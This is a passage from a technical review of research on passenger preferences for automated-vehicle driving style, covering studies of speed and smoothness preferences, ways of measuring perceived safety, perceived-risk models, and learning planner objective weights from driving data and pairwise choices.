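Delmas and colleagues asked about a single part of driving style, speed. In an online study, 103 French speakers read short descriptions of trips that varied the road, the weather and the amount of traffic. For each, they gave the speed at which they would drive and the speed at which they would want a partly automated car to drive. The instructions said that there would be no penalty for speeding. The averages, in km/h, were as follows:

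| Road | Weather | Own speed | Preferred automated speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | Clear | 128.5 | 125.2 |
| Motorway | Very rainy | 107.2 | 103.5 |
| Secondary road | Clear | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Secondary road | Very rainy | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Town | Clear | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Town | Very rainy | 43.7 | 40.7 |

In every case, people wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would drive themselves. On a clear motorway, this adds little more than a minute to a 100-kilometre trip. Heavy rain had a much larger effect, lowering both their own speed and the speed they wanted from the car by more than 20 km/h on the motorway. A car that copied people's own speeds would therefore respond to weather nearly as they wanted but drive slightly too fast overall. However, people were answering about imagined trips, and a passenger in a real downpour might want a larger margin.

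In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen participants drove a motorway route in a moving simulator, then rode in an automated car and used a screen to adjust settings such as acceleration, following distance and overtaking during the ride. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed nearer the lane centre and left larger gaps.

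This is the most direct way of revealing what passengers want, but the study was small, and the paper reports no significance tests. Everyone drove first and rode second, so practice or tiredness could have influenced their choices. Lane centring was not among the listed settings, which suggests that the software rather than the passenger controlled how closely the car kept to the centre of the lane. Some of the smoothness may also have come from the software.

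Shah and colleagues go further and describe automated preferences as often "inversely related" to manual driving, because a measure of similarity between the two was negative for most people. The negative values may result from how the measure was calculated. Suppose three people drive at 130, 125 and 120 km/h and choose 115, 110 and 105 km/h for the automated car. The fastest driver still chooses the fastest automated speed. But if the researchers subtract the overall average of 117.5 km/h from every speed, all the manual values are positive and all the automated ones negative, so each person seems to prefer the opposite of how they drive. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers standardised the two conditions together in this way.

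### Why people may prefer a human style but not their own

These findings conflict less than they first seem to, because people can prefer almost any competent human driver to a jerky machine and also prefer a calm driver to themselves. The alternative to human driving in Leeds was a network with an uneven speed, while the alternative to one's own steering in Germany was a gentler and more consistent driver.

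The same motion can also feel rougher to a passenger, who cannot anticipate it as a driver can. Participants in Vasile and colleagues' study seemed aware of this. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), they rated their own driving 2.6 on average but thought a front-seat passenger would rate it 2.9.

If people also believe they drive more calmly than they do, a passenger who asks for a car that "drives like me" may want a gentler style than their own. A planner trained on recordings of that passenger's driving would then drive less gently than they want.

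The same problem affects planners that learn from human drivers in general. A good recording shows what a driver accepted while in control, but passengers may need calmer driving to be comfortable. Haselberger and colleagues' Passive style is human-like in that its settings come from real drivers, but from near the gentle end of the range. A planner trained to reproduce average driving would not reproduce that style.

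Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a defensive car tended to make people press the accelerator and an aggressive one tended to make them brake. The accelerator presses suggest that some of them found the defensive car too slow.

### Weather, traffic and the purpose of the trip

Context can matter as much as the choice of style. Haselberger and colleagues asked participants at set points how relaxed they felt. Higher numbers mean more relaxed:

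| Style | Dry | Rain | No oncoming truck | Oncoming truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Rail | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Replay | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Sportive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Rain made Passive and Sportive significantly less relaxing, because the car drove as it did on a dry road. Replay's rating rose slightly, perhaps because participants had steered more carefully in the wet when making that recording. The rise was not significant, but it points to an advantage of imitating people, who adapt to conditions without an engineer having to list them.

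Oncoming trucks made every style except Passive significantly less relaxing. Passive was the only style that moved appreciably out of the way, shifting by 22 centimetres. Yet only 15% of participants said afterwards that they had clearly noticed differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic. People seem to prefer the shift but would be unlikely to mention it. Passive was also gentler in other ways, so the shift may not explain the whole effect.

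Passengers may also want an automated car to leave more room than they would when driving. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, cite a study by Abe, Sato and Itoh of automated cars passing bicycles and scooters. People felt more comfortable and trusted the car more when it steered out earlier and passed with a wider gap, even if they did not drive that way themselves.

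Road type affects preferences partly because it affects speed. On Peng and colleagues' rural sections, the preference for Defensive over Turner grew as bends got tighter, except in the very tightest. In the villages, where every style was slow, the shape of the road had less effect, and participants saw little difference between Aggressive and Turner. Comparing styles on a village street could therefore miss a preference that is obvious at 60 mph.

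The reason for a manoeuvre can also change how people judge it. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* describes a study by Carlowitz and colleagues in which people were generally more comfortable with gentle braking but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. In the paper's own interviews, after a 20-minute ride around Delft, the Netherlands, two of the 27 older passengers said the right style depended on the trip. One wanted a relaxed ride on holiday but a faster one when late for an appointment.

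### Age, sensation seeking and trust

The evidence on age is contradictory. In a 2018 simulator study by Hartwich and colleagues, which several of these papers cite, drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred their own style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. Older people may drive slowly to compensate for slower reactions, which would give them no reason to want a car that reacts quickly to drive slowly too. But Vasile and colleagues also cite a study in which younger drivers rejected their own style most strongly, and another in which older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one.

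The Delft interviews give some idea of what older passengers want, but they don't show which style passengers would choose, because everyone had the same kind of ride. The four hidden drivers had instructions to brake gently and keep large distances. Most passengers compared the ride with human driving, including their own. They liked the early braking and generous gaps, and most described the style favourably. One said, "It drives more riskily than I'm used to, but that's perhaps my age." Another found it over-cautious.

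In the Leeds experiment, sensation seeking affected ratings of naturalness more than ratings of comfort. The 11 participants with the highest sensation-seeking scores rated Aggressive and Defensive about equally natural, while the other 13 rated Defensive much more natural. Both groups found Defensive the most comfortable, so people who drive fast can recognise fast driving as their own style and still not want it as passengers. Vasile and colleagues cite another study in which both assertive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive car, and a third that found this preference only among defensive drivers.

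Trust may explain some of the remaining variation. Delmas and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in automated cars from 1 to 5 and fitted a line to the results:

$$\text{preferred automated speed} - \text{own speed} = -9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust}.$$

Someone with the lowest trust would want the car to drive about 8 km/h slower than they do, and someone with the highest would want almost exactly their own speed. Trust accounted for only about 15% of the variation between people, so it would be a poor basis for setting any individual's speed. Still, the link suggests that some of the demand for caution comes from doubts about the technology and could fade as people get used to it.

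Passengers who prefer very gentle driving on their first ride might find it boring by their fiftieth. None of these experiments lasted long enough to find out. A drive in the Leeds simulator took about 15 minutes, and the ride in Delft took 20. Even in that time, several of the Delft passengers relaxed and paid less attention to what the car was doing.

The samples are another reason for caution. The main experiments used licensed drivers because the comparison required participants with their own driving style. Vasile and colleagues' participants spent about seven hours a week driving and fewer than three as passengers. People who usually ride as passengers may be more tolerant of other people's driving, or more sensitive to it. Robotaxis will also carry children and blind people, who have no driving style to copy.

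### What a style label contains

Words such as "defensive" cover several kinds of motion. Haselberger and colleagues' Passive and Sportive styles differ in acceleration, braking, speed through bends, lane position and reaction to trucks. Participants clearly preferred Passive, but the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed. An engineer who copied only the Passive style's acceleration limits might leave out what participants liked.

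The labels also vary between studies. Passive allowed up to 3.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about four times the level that participants in de Winkel and colleagues' motion experiment called "so-so". Its average comfort rating was still 8.4 out of 10, though passengers could see the bends coming and the car would have reached the limit only in the sharpest ones. Both Passive and Rail would pass nuPlan's check on sideways acceleration, although passengers found Passive more comfortable.

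Experiments that vary one quantity at a time are more useful for writing an objective. Peng and colleagues cite work in which researchers separately changed the timing and strength of acceleration and jerk on a simulated motorway. Its recommendations included low jerk when speeding up and slowing down and, for lane changes, an early peak in acceleration, so that passengers can feel that the car has begun to act. A single penalty on jerk would encourage smooth braking but not the early peak in acceleration during lane changes.

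### Fixed profiles and adjustable settings

A car can offer driving style as a few fixed profiles, as some cars on sale already do. In the planner, each profile sets values such as target speed, following distance, acceleration limits, and the weights on comfort and progress. An earlier study by Shah and colleagues' group defined three profiles for motorways, called defensive, relaxed and sporty. Participants often chose one of them, which suggests that people find named profiles easy to use.

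The disadvantage of a profile is that it sets speed, following distance and lane-changing style together. Someone who wants to travel fast but keep a long gap to the car in front may find the sporty profile follows too closely and the defensive one is too slow. If Basu and colleagues' result for lane changes is right, even a typical passenger might want a defensive car that changes lanes briskly.

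Separate settings can represent such combinations. Five settings with three levels each give 243 possible styles instead of three. But passengers may not notice most of the differences, since many in Haselberger and colleagues' study had trouble telling four styles apart. They would also have to know that a setting matters to them, and few would think to ask for 22 centimetres of extra room beside a truck. Shah and colleagues recommend presets that passengers can adjust. This is a sensible compromise, but their experiment did not compare it with presets or separate settings alone.

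Neither approach handles context unless the values can change during a trip. Delmas and colleagues' scenarios had 12 combinations of road, weather and traffic, and passengers are unlikely to enter a speed for each. A planner could instead learn from manual driving how people slow down for rain or traffic, then subtract a few kilometres per hour for the passenger. This would keep the most useful part of imitation without the parts people dislike. The speed limit would have to remain a hard constraint, so a passenger who usually speeds could not have the car match their own driving style.

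Adjusting speed and smoothness would not resolve some complaints. On the German motorway, people who did not choose the car's style differed most clearly from those who did in how they rated its lane choice, with average comfort ratings of −1.21 and 0.21 respectively. Some wanted the car to move left to go faster or to make room for a merging car, and others wanted it to return to the right. An objective made up of acceleration, jerk and following distance does not account for lane choice, so a car could annoy these passengers for an entire trip even if it drove smoothly.

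## Measuring whether passengers feel safe

Some complaints about driving style come from fear. Passengers can feel unsafe even when a crash is unlikely, because they judge the risk by what they can see, and they cannot see what the car has detected.

A ride can also feel unsafe without being rough. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026), 28 people took automated drives in a simulator that did not move, so they felt no braking or swaying. In the city, they reported the most discomfort at roadworks on a fast road, followed by approaches to red lights. The car handled both situations correctly. Beggiato and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether the car had noticed the red lights.

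### The same stop with and without a pedestrian

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of the difference between feeling safe and riding smoothly. In a moving simulator, 32 people rode in a car that rounded a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign. The car drove in either a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian crossing in front of it. The pedestrian made the car wait longer but did not change how it accelerated, braked or turned. Throughout each drive, participants rated their comfort by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable).

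The dynamic style was less comfortable than the calm one even without the pedestrian. The pedestrian made no significant difference to people's lowest ratings with the calm style, but doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style. The car's motion was the same with or without the pedestrian, so people were probably thinking about what would happen if the car failed to stop. An objective that measures only acceleration and jerk would give both dynamic drives the same score.

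Some participants said that the calm stop for the pedestrian had increased their trust, and comfort generally rose once the car had stopped.

Van Elburg and colleagues removed ratings that looked inconsistent between repeats, judging partly by eye, and each condition lost between 7 and 11 of its 32 participants. They had also falsely warned participants before the last four drives that the car might hit a pedestrian. One participant then found a repeated drive more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was identical.

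### Questionnaires after a ride

The vehicle motion in that simulator came from a car on a test track at Griesheim in Germany. Scharringa (2025) analyses the track study in *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, a master's thesis at TU Delft. Each study collected ratings from its own group of 32 participants, one in the car and the other in the simulator. However, the studies share recorded driving and several researchers, so their agreement does not show that the results would hold for another driver's idea of calm and dynamic driving.

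The track study was a Wizard-of-Oz experiment with a professional driver. Each lap had five scenarios: a pedestrian in plain view, roadworks, a pedestrian behind an obstruction, a car cutting in, and a car to follow. Passengers rode four laps, alternating between calm and aggressive driving and starting with a calm lap. When the car stopped after a scenario, they rated on five-point scales how safe they had felt during the ride, how safe they had felt near the pedestrian, roadworks or other vehicle, and how comfortable the motion had been.

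All three ratings fell sharply when the driving was aggressive. Ratings of safety near the pedestrian or other object correlated at 0.64 with ratings of the motion, so the two overlap but are not interchangeable.

Questionnaires are cheap and can cover safety and motion separately. Their main weakness is that passengers answer already knowing that nothing bad happened. Most answers on the track were positive, and several people reported feeling "very safe" during aggressive scenarios, though Scharringa wonders whether some of them were being polite.

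The car-following scenario could have separated passengers' fear from their reaction to rough motion in a real car. In the aggressive version, the car followed 12 metres behind the vehicle ahead at a target speed of 50 km/h, a gap of about 0.9 seconds, but its acceleration never exceeded 1 m/s². In the calm version, the gap was nearly five seconds. However, passengers did not rate this scenario separately because it followed the cut-in without a stop.

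### Hand-held controls

A control that passengers move during the ride avoids hindsight and shows which moment bothered them. Beggiato and colleagues used a lever that people pressed harder as their discomfort rose, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same people came back a year later, their average discomfort on an identical city drive correlated at 0.71 with the first year's. For drives that repeatedly approached a slower truck, the correlation was 0.82, even though the second year's version was more alarming.

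This suggests that a car could keep a record of how easily a passenger gets uneasy. But some of the consistency may come from how people use a lever. Seven participants never pressed it on the first city drive, and four of those never pressed it on the second either. They may have been relaxed, or they may not have bothered to press it. Regular passengers could also change more in a year than people who took no automated rides in between.

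The timing of such ratings can be unreliable. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) used ratings from drivers who supervised a simulated automated car and pressed a sensor on the steering wheel to show how much risk they felt. The drivers tended to press in a fixed pattern regardless of the actual risk at that moment, so the study used the height of the peaks in their ratings and ignored the timing.

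He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short video clips of motorway driving and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each. From the 141,628 ratings, they estimated how perceived risk had changed within each clip, assuming that it rises quickly after an event and falls more slowly.

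The results show that a single score can hide differences in how risk varies over time. In one clip, the car followed another closely throughout. In a second, the car in front braked suddenly. The estimated peaks were nearly equal, at 5.4 and 5.1 out of 10, but average risk was 5.4 in the first clip and 2.8 in the second.

As a check, the researchers applied the method to nine simulator events for which they also had continuous ratings. The typical error was 0.29 points. That simulator experiment, like the one from 2023, had 18 events in which a car merged and braked hard. If the two are the same experiment, the check provides little evidence of when people actually became afraid.

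### Skin conductance, pupils and heart rate

Bodily signals can be measured without effort from the passenger. The most common is skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands respond to arousal. A rise does not show what caused the arousal, so fear, motion sickness and mental effort can look the same.

On the test track, a neural network used 30 seconds of skin conductance data to distinguish calm from aggressive driving with 88.6% accuracy for people who were not in its training data. It predicted exactly how safe those people said they felt only 30% of the time. A baseline that always gave the same rating was right 39% of the time, though the network was better at recognising the rarer ratings. When Scharringa looked at calm and aggressive laps separately, most of the correlations between skin conductance and ratings disappeared. Skin conductance could show a large change in driving,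 but not the smaller differences an engineer needs to fine-tune a planner.

Tuning the network to each person raised exact matches to 58%. Its predictions were within one point of the person's answer 88% of the time, but the constant baseline was that close 75% of the time. A robotaxi would also need several completed questionnaires from a passenger before it could tune the network to them.

Van Elburg and colleagues predicted the position of the comfort knob from skin conductance and the car's acceleration. On the 0-to-10 scale, the average error was 1.33 points with acceleration alone, 1.66 with skin conductance alone and 1.35 with both. The combined model's predictions were within their margin of error 65% of the time, compared with 63% for acceleration alone. Skin conductance therefore added very little, although they call the result promising. Every drive in the same style had identical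 motion, so the model could learn at which point in that drive people felt uncomfortable, and it might do much worse on another road.

In the nine simulator events from the 2025 study by He and colleagues, pupils typically widened 0.4 seconds before the estimated rise in perceived risk, and heart rate responded 2.5 seconds after it. The size of these responses did not reliably indicate how much risk people felt, though nine events are too few to rule out a link.

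### Facial expression

Facial expressions could in theory distinguish fear from other kinds of arousal. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this on the most uncomfortable of their four conditions, the dynamic drive with the pedestrian. They could analyse 24 faces, and 15 of them stayed neutral. Of the nine people who reacted, eight looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. The software detected fear less than any other emotion.

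The software is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, and the lighting and camera position were poor. But the researchers also watched the recordings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. People may not look frightened when they feel unsafe, particularly in a simulator. An earlier study they cite classified about 31,000 images of simulator passengers and found no fear either.

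The smiles were probably signs of relief, so a controller that learns from emotion scores, like the one in the next section, could be rewarded for scaring its passengers.

*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this result. It is a public dataset from 31 people who took two automated drives in a stationary simulator. They rated their trust in the car 17 times and continuously reported discomfort with a lever, while sensors recorded heart rate, gaze and facial expression. The best model predicted trust on a scale from 1 to 10 with 94% accuracy, and facial expression was the most useful input.

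That accuracy is probably inflated. Bhalla and colleagues filled in trust values between the votes and cut the recordings into ten-second windows that started a tenth of a second apart, so each window shared 99% of its data with the next. They do not report keeping each person's windows together when they split the data for testing, so the model may have scored well by recognising windows almost identical to ones it had trained on. The high score for trust is therefore weak evidence that camera recordings can be used to estimate how safe a new passenger feels. For discomfort, the best model explained only 17% of the variation.

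All of these measurements also come too late to help a planner choose a trajectory, because it has to predict how each option would feel to passengers before the car follows it. Skin conductance, for example, usually responds one to five seconds after an event. A camera or sensor could still help the car adjust the weights in its objective for the rest of the trip.

### Gentle braking that starts too late

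The drives behind a truck show why the timing of braking matters. The simulated car approached at 100 km/h while the truck drove at 80 km/h. In the first year, the car began to brake 12.5 metres behind the truck and got as close as 9.2 metres. In the second year, it began to brake at 6 metres and got as close as 2.7 metres. The gap shrank by 3.3 metres during braking in both years, so the car braked about equally hard, and nobody could feel the braking in either case. Discomfort was still substantially higher when the car braked later. Average ratings of the city drive hardly changed over the same year, so time probably does not explain the increase.

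The simulated car braked hard, at roughly 4.7 m/s² by this calculation, but gentle braking can also start too late. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) comes up behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s and cannot overtake. It brakes at 0.8 m/s², gentler than even the shuttle bus limit of 0.9 m/s², and only the moment it starts braking can vary. Whenever it starts, matching the lorry's speed takes 6.25 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 15.6 metres.

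| | Early start | Late start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap when braking starts | 50 m | 20 m |
| Braking | 0.8 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Lowest time to collision | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| Final gap | 34.4 m | 4.4 m |
| Final time gap | 2.3 s | 0.3 s |

The two plans get the same score on any measure based on acceleration and jerk. The selector in *Mosaic* counts time to collision only up to three seconds, so it would give both plans full marks on that measure too. The late plan scores higher on progress because it puts the car 30 metres further ahead.

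The passenger ends up less than five metres behind a lorry, which is safe only if the car reacts much faster than a human driver could.

### Time to collision and time gap

The simplest predictors of perceived risk are two ratios:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}, \qquad \text{time gap} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{own speed}}.$$

When the car matches the lorry's speed, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite however small the gap. The time gap covers that case but doesn't account for how quickly the car is closing on the lorry. Neither ratio, in this form, covers another car drifting in from the next lane.

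### The driver's risk field

*Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) covers risk from the side as well as from ahead. Its model, the driver's risk field, estimates perceived risk in three steps:

1. It predicts the car's path from its current speed and steering angle.
2. It lays a field over the road around that path. The field represents the driver's belief about where the car might soon be, so it is highest just in front of the car and fades with distance.
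3. It gives each object a cost according to how dangerous hitting it would be, multiplies that cost by the field at each point, and adds up the results.

The height of the field at a point is

$$z = p\,(s - vt)^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *s* is the distance along the predicted path, *d* the distance to the side of it, *v* the car's speed, *t* how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and *p* a constant. The width *σ* grows with distance and with the steering angle.

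Speed has a large effect on perceived risk. If the driver looks three seconds ahead, an object 15 metres away on the path counts as 2,025*p* at 20 m/s and 225*p* at 10 m/s, a ninth as much.

The field came from an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers steered around obstacles that suddenly appeared at various positions, and rated them. To set the parameters for the full model, Kolekar and colleagues used 20 drives by one 25-year-old volunteer, half normal and half faster. They compared the model with published findings on seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars and oncoming traffic. It mostly reproduced the trends, such as slowing down on narrower roads and moving away from parked cars. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about how people drive, but it does not show that passengers would feel safe at the same distances.

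### How hard a collision would be to avoid

The 2023 model from He and colleagues assumes that people feel at risk when a collision would be hard to avoid. Its inputs are the positions, velocities and accelerations of the car and one other vehicle. The calculation works as follows:

1. It adjusts both velocities for current acceleration and adds an "imaginary" velocity towards the other vehicle, because either one might do something unexpected.
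2. It checks whether the vehicles are on a collision course, meaning that the other vehicle gets closer while staying in the same direction as seen from the car.
3. If so, it finds the smallest change in the car's velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take it off that course. The size of this change, $\lVert v_g \rVert$, is the avoidance difficulty.
4. It multiplies the difficulty by a factor that grows with speed, because faster crashes are worse.

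The result is

$$R = \lVert v_g \rVert \left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference speed such as the speed limit.

For a vehicle straight ahead, the smallest change is usually a slight move to the side. If both vehicles have width *w*, the gap is *g* and the closing speed is *c*, the geometry gives approximately

$$\lVert v_g \rVert \approx \frac{wc}{g},$$

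provided the gap is much longer than the vehicles are wide. This is the width divided by the time to collision. Without the imaginary velocity, the model would therefore find no risk in following the lorry at 4.4 metres once the speeds match. With an imaginary closing speed of 4 m/s and vehicles 1.8 metres wide, the difficulty is about 1.5 m/s after the late start and 0.2 m/s after the early one. The model now identifies the plan that would worry a passenger.

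He and colleagues fitted the model to two sets of simulator ratings, one with 414 ratings of cars merging in front of an automated car and braking, and one with 2,496 ratings of stationary obstacles that appeared in front of people driving manually. They compared the model with the driver's risk field and with a simple regression that uses only the gap and how hard the car in front brakes. The table gives typical errors on a 0-to-10 scale.

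| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, fitted to obstacles | Obstacles, fitted to merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance difficulty | 2.25 | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Driver's risk field | 2.58 | 2.17 | 5.14 | 3.19 |
| Regression | 2.18 | 3.20 | 7.72 | 3.20 |

Each of the other two models was slightly better on the data it was designed for, but the avoidance model hardly got worse when fitted to one dataset and tested on the other. This matters because a car will meet situations for which nobody has collected ratings.

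An error of more than two points is still large. The model explained about 90% of the variation in average ratings of different events, so it predicts how risky people in general find a situation much better than how risky one passenger finds it.

The larger 2025 study tested both models again. On motorway events outside the fitting data, typical errors were 1.62 for the avoidance-difficulty model, 2.12 for the risk-field model and 0.51 for a neural network that used the vehicles' motion. The network was clearly more accurate on this data, but all three predicted the estimated risk curves, not the ratings themselves. The people who watched the clips also did not feel any motion.

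### Adding perceived risk to a planner

A planner can evaluate any of these models for each candidate trajectory, using its predictions of where other road users will be. He et al. suggest using their model as a cost, a constraint or a reference value.

Perceived risk can be added as a penalty to the weighted sum with time and comfort. In the lorry example, starting late saves two seconds. If the car then follows the lorry for a minute, the difference in avoidance difficulty, summed over that minute, is about 78 metres. The early start therefore has the lower total penalty once the weight on perceived risk exceeds 2/78, or about 0.026 seconds per metre. Summing perceived risk over time penalises long periods of mild unease, while using its peak would penalise brief scares. The two motorway clips with similar peaks suggest that a planner may need both measures.

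An objective that penalizes perceived risk also always favours less of it, so a large weight could produce the overcautious driving that some passengers dislike. Kolekar and colleagues use a threshold instead. Their model drives at its desired speed and slows down or steers away only when perceived risk exceeds a set level. Human drivers similarly do not constantly correct their position as long as it seems safe enough. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* reports that, in a model of two drivers merging, changing each driver's threshold makes the behaviour more aggressive or more conservative. A threshold could therefore serve as a driving-style setting.

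Computing time is another constraint. The avoidance model took about 2.8 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor for one other vehicle. Scoring 15 candidates at 20 moments each would take over 0.8 seconds, which is too slow for a planner that has to react quickly in traffic. The published version searches a grid of possible velocities, so it could probably be made faster.

### When perceived and actual risk diverge

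A planner that lowers perceived risk does not necessarily lower the risk of a crash. A planner based on the driver's risk field speeds up at junctions, because the road is more open there and the field leaves out cars that are not yet in view. Kolekar and colleagues propose adding an artificial penalty to junctions, but designers would have to think of every such case. The field also extends only in front of the car, so a planner that minimised it might brake sharply to widen the gap ahead while another driver was following closely behind.

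A car can also reassure people without driving any differently. Beggiato and colleagues suggest telling passengers that the car has detected a red light and will soon slow down. This is useful if the message is true, but a false message may stop someone from intervening, which matters most in cars that rely on a driver to supervise.

The opposite mistake is to reject a safe manoeuvre because it feels dangerous. A car may need to brake hard for a cyclist whom the passenger hasn't seen, or move towards the centre line to get a view past a parked van. If the planner gives too much weight to perceived risk, it may choose a trajectory that feels safer but is more likely to end in a crash.

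Engineers can reduce both dangers by making actual collision risk a separate hard constraint and using perceived risk only to rank the trajectories that satisfy it. Such a planner would choose the early start with the lorry and still brake as hard as necessary for the cyclist.

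## Learning passenger preferences from driving data and choices

A planner's objective may include time, acceleration, motion sickness and perceived risk, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. Engineers usually set these weights by trial and error. They can instead estimate them from recordings of how people drive, or from people's choices between different rides.

### Inferring weights from recorded driving

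Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from someone's driving, to driving style in 2015. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. An engineer chooses the attributes, such as travel time and squared acceleration, and records a person driving.
2. The software guesses a set of weights and calculates which trajectories would be best, or most likely, under them.
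3. It compares those trajectories with the recorded ones. If they brake harder than the driver did, it raises the weight on acceleration.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the two sets of trajectories have similar attributes on average.

The earlier stopping example is simple enough to solve directly. The best braking rate there was $a = 1/\sqrt{2w}$, where *w* is the weight on squared acceleration. Turning this around gives

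$$w = \frac{1}{2a^2}.$$

A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² appears to have a weight of 0.125, and one who brakes at 3 m/s² appears to have a weight of about 0.056.

This method works only if the driver had a real choice. Plan A, which brakes at 1.5 m/s² from the start, is the gentlest stop that fits into the 75 metres, so choosing it shows only that the weight is above about 0.22. The estimate is also wrong if the driver braked at 3 m/s² because they noticed the queue late, since the software would treat a lapse of attention as tolerance of hard braking.

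Even a perfect estimate from driving data describes someone's preferences as a driver, and most experiments on driving style found that people want to be driven more gently than they drive. Someone who brakes at 2.5 m/s² when driving but would like 1.8 m/s² as a passenger needs a weight of 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 that their driving implies. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, criticise earlier work on personalisation for mostly checking how well a model copies someone's manual driving, without asking whether that person is happier with the result.

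### Inferring weights from choices

In preference learning, people choose which of two trajectories they prefer, so they don't have to give demonstrations. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed this method for driving because some manoeuvres are hard to demonstrate and people struggle to put a number on how good a trajectory is. It also suits passengers who cannot drive.

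The usual method gives each trajectory a utility *U* and assumes that a person chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(U(A) - U(B))\right)}.$$

If the utilities are equal, the choice is a coin toss. The further apart they are, the more predictable it becomes.

For the two stops, let the utility be −(time + *w* × summed squared acceleration). Plan A takes 10 seconds and has a sum of 22.5, while Plan B takes 6.875 seconds and has a sum of 60. The difference is

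$$U(A) - U(B) = 37.5w - 3.125.$$

With *w* = 0.1 this is 0.625, and the passenger chooses Plan A about 65% of the time. With *w* = 0.05 it is −1.25, and they choose Plan A about 22% of the time.

The software learns the weight by applying the same formula in reverse. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two weights, 0.05 and 0.1, and the passenger chooses Plan A. The probability of 0.1 rises to 75%, because that weight made the choice more likely. If the passenger chooses Plan A again, it rises to 90%. If they then choose Plan B, it falls to 79%. The model allows for some inconsistency, so one contradictory choice doesn't undo the others. A real system does this for many combinations of weights at once.

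The formula also assumes that people choose a plan with a one-second advantage 73% of the time. It can therefore give the wrong weight for a passenger who chooses more consistently. If someone whose true weight is 0.1 chooses Plan A 92% of the time, the formula gives a weight of about 0.15. Some versions include a separate parameter for consistency to prevent this.

Sadigh and colleagues' method also generates pairs of trajectories for people to compare, and selects the pair for which the answer should rule out the most remaining combinations of weights. In simulated driving, it found the right objective faster than methods that did not generate or select comparisons this way.

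### When the rider's reason is missing from the objective

Now suppose the passenger chose Plan A because Plan B kept the car at full speed for three seconds, which made them afraid it hadn't detected the obstacle. The utility has no term for this fear, so the software can attribute the choice only to Plan A's gentler braking, and it raises *w*.

The mistake does no harm at this stop. A high enough *w* makes the car brake gently, and to stop gently within 75 metres it must brake early, as the passenger wanted.

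In the lorry example from the previous section, by contrast, the car brakes equally gently whether it starts early or late, but starting late leaves it less than five metres from the lorry. Summed squared acceleration is 4 in both cases, so *w* cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the two seconds saved by starting late. The model therefore predicts that the passenger will prefer the late start 88% of the time. A thousand more choices of Plan A over Plan B would not change this prediction, because it does not depend on *w*.

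If the passenger were asked to compare the early and late starts directly and kept choosing the early one, the model would look badly wrong, and an engineer could work out that an attribute was missing. But software that picks questions to learn about *w* is unlikely to ask this one, because under its model the answer provides no information about *w*.

When an engineer chooses the attributes in advance, learning from driving data or from choices can correct their weights but cannot add a missing attribute. The learned objective may still work well where the missing attribute correlates with an included one, as early braking does with gentle braking in many ordinary stops.

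### How many comparisons it takes

In a user study for *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), people compared simulated trajectories, aiming for safe and efficient driving. About 70 comparisons were enough for the learned objective to produce sensible driving in that scenario. The study reports the weights on the objective's four attributes after 150 comparisons.

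A person can compare 70 pairs of ten-second clips in less than half an hour. In a real car, each comparison requires two drives along the same road, so at five minutes per drive, 70 comparisons would take nearly 12 hours. But people watching clips feel no motion, so clips are better for questions about gaps and lane choice than about jerk or nausea.

Choosing questions well reduces the number needed, but the chosen questions can be hard to answer. According to *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), software that only minimises its uncertainty may show people trajectories they can hardly tell apart. This can happen when a method looks for pairs with an unpredictable answer, since the answer is also unpredictable when the two rides are almost identical. For example, a choice between braking at 1.5 and 1.6 m/s² in the 75-metre stop gives a nearly even split whether *w* is 0.05 or 0.1, so the answer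 provides almost no information about *w*. The paper's remedy is to balance what the software would learn from an answer against how confidently a person can give it.

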